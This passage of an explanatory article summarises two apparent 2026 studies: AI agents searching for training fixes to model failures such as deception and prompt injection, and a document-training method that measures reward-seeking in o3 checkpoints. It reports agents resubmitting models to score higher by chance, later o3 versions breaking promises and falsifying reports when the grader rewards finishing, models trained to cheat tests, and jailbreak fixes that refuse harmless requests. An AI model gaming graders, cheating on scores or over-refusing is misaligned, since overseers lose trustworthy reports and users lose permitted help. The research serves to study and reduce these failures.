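| Reward hacking | Exploiting the score instead of doing the task | Visible scoring, rubric tampering | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers without knowledge | Stated confidence, unanswerable questions | Science questions |

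Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each attempt trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and another AI model checked their code. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

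The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when the shares are uneven. For example, shares of 50%, 50% and 2% average 34% but have a geometric mean of 17%.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for further tests. The chosen methods kept their advantage on the held-out benchmark when applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke the failure and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. Because Petri was not used to choose the methods, these results are the cleanest evidence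 that the gains carry over.

Another experiment shows why the agents needed several benchmarks. When they had only one benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. Methods developed on a single jailbreak benchmark also gave almost no average gain on other benchmarks. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, the highest-scoring methods tended to refuse harmless requests too, and only a separate check excluded them.

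The fixes reduced the failures but did not always come close to eliminating them. In a more detailed Petri test, the top-ranked method for prompt injection had a harm rating of 2.1, but the top-ranked method for deception had 5.7. A method from the middle of the deception ranking had a similar rating of 5.4, so beyond that point higher benchmark scores no longer meant safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures and treat the pattern as an open question.

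All ten reported methods also reduced accuracy at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A method failed the check on general ability only if its score was clearly below the original. With these sample sizes, that meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points, so a method could pass despite a substantial loss.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each method. Chen and colleagues implemented these methods and found that the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

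This comparison strongly favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not see any results or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. They differ mainly in the details, so much of the gap in their results may come from trial and error. Still, in 30 new searches that started from the human ideas, the agents did no better than when they chose their own starting point.

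Repeated attempts can also raise a score by luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 was among the reported methods.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the released model. But Petri supplied both the score the agent was trying to raise and the final result, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on small models. The approach also depends on failures that someone can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is too hard to supervise for this approach to work, so people and AI agents could miss systematic errors and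 wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

### Two motives for the same behaviour

A model may behave well on every benchmark because it has learned to seek approval from whatever is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Researchers can't use ordinary training data to distinguish it from trying to do what the developers intend, because the grader usually rewards the intended behaviour. CoinRun has the same ambiguity, with the end of the level in place of the grader's approval.

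The researchers separate the two motives by changing what a model has learned about the grader.

1. Choose a harmless feature of computer code, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which the grader prefers single quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes.
3. Generate a matching set with the preferences reversed.
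4. Train one copy of the model on each set.
5. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks that do not mention these preferences, and compare how often they use single quotes.

If R is the rate of single quotes, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers single) − logit R(grader prefers double)

where logit R = log [R / (1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the leadership. The documents describe what each side prefers but never show a model complying, so the model can't simply imitate an example.

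The opposing preferences are essential because, when the researchers changed only one side's preference in early experiments, models inferred that the others shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model may then recognise that it is being tested and choose the answer that makes it look well behaved.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right target every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was right for the grader and leadership models, but showed the user model slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader from the start. Training did shift it towards users, so the method seems better at detecting changes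 than at giving an absolute ranking.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The later versions followed the grader more, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks. When the documents put users, leadership and EU law in conflict with one another, the gaps changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later versions simply learned more from any document, which would have widened those gaps too.

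The same method works for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

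The documents did not teach the late version to lie, since the 87% is close to its rate before it saw any of them. The large change came from its learning that the grader rewards honesty. A similar difference appeared in a task that tempts the model to falsify a report. A developer who tested only when honesty seemed to be rewarded could therefore conclude that a model was honest when its honesty depended on the grader.

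Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. When the models chose between two ways of writing a loop, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models seem to have learned something broader than a few specific ways to cheat.

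Running this test before and after a fix could show whether the fix changed a model's motives or only taught it what graders penalise. However, the result for o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The researchers also had to revise the documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results. If the test found no reward-seeking in a new model, the model might not seek reward, or the documents might have failed to change what it had learned about the grader.
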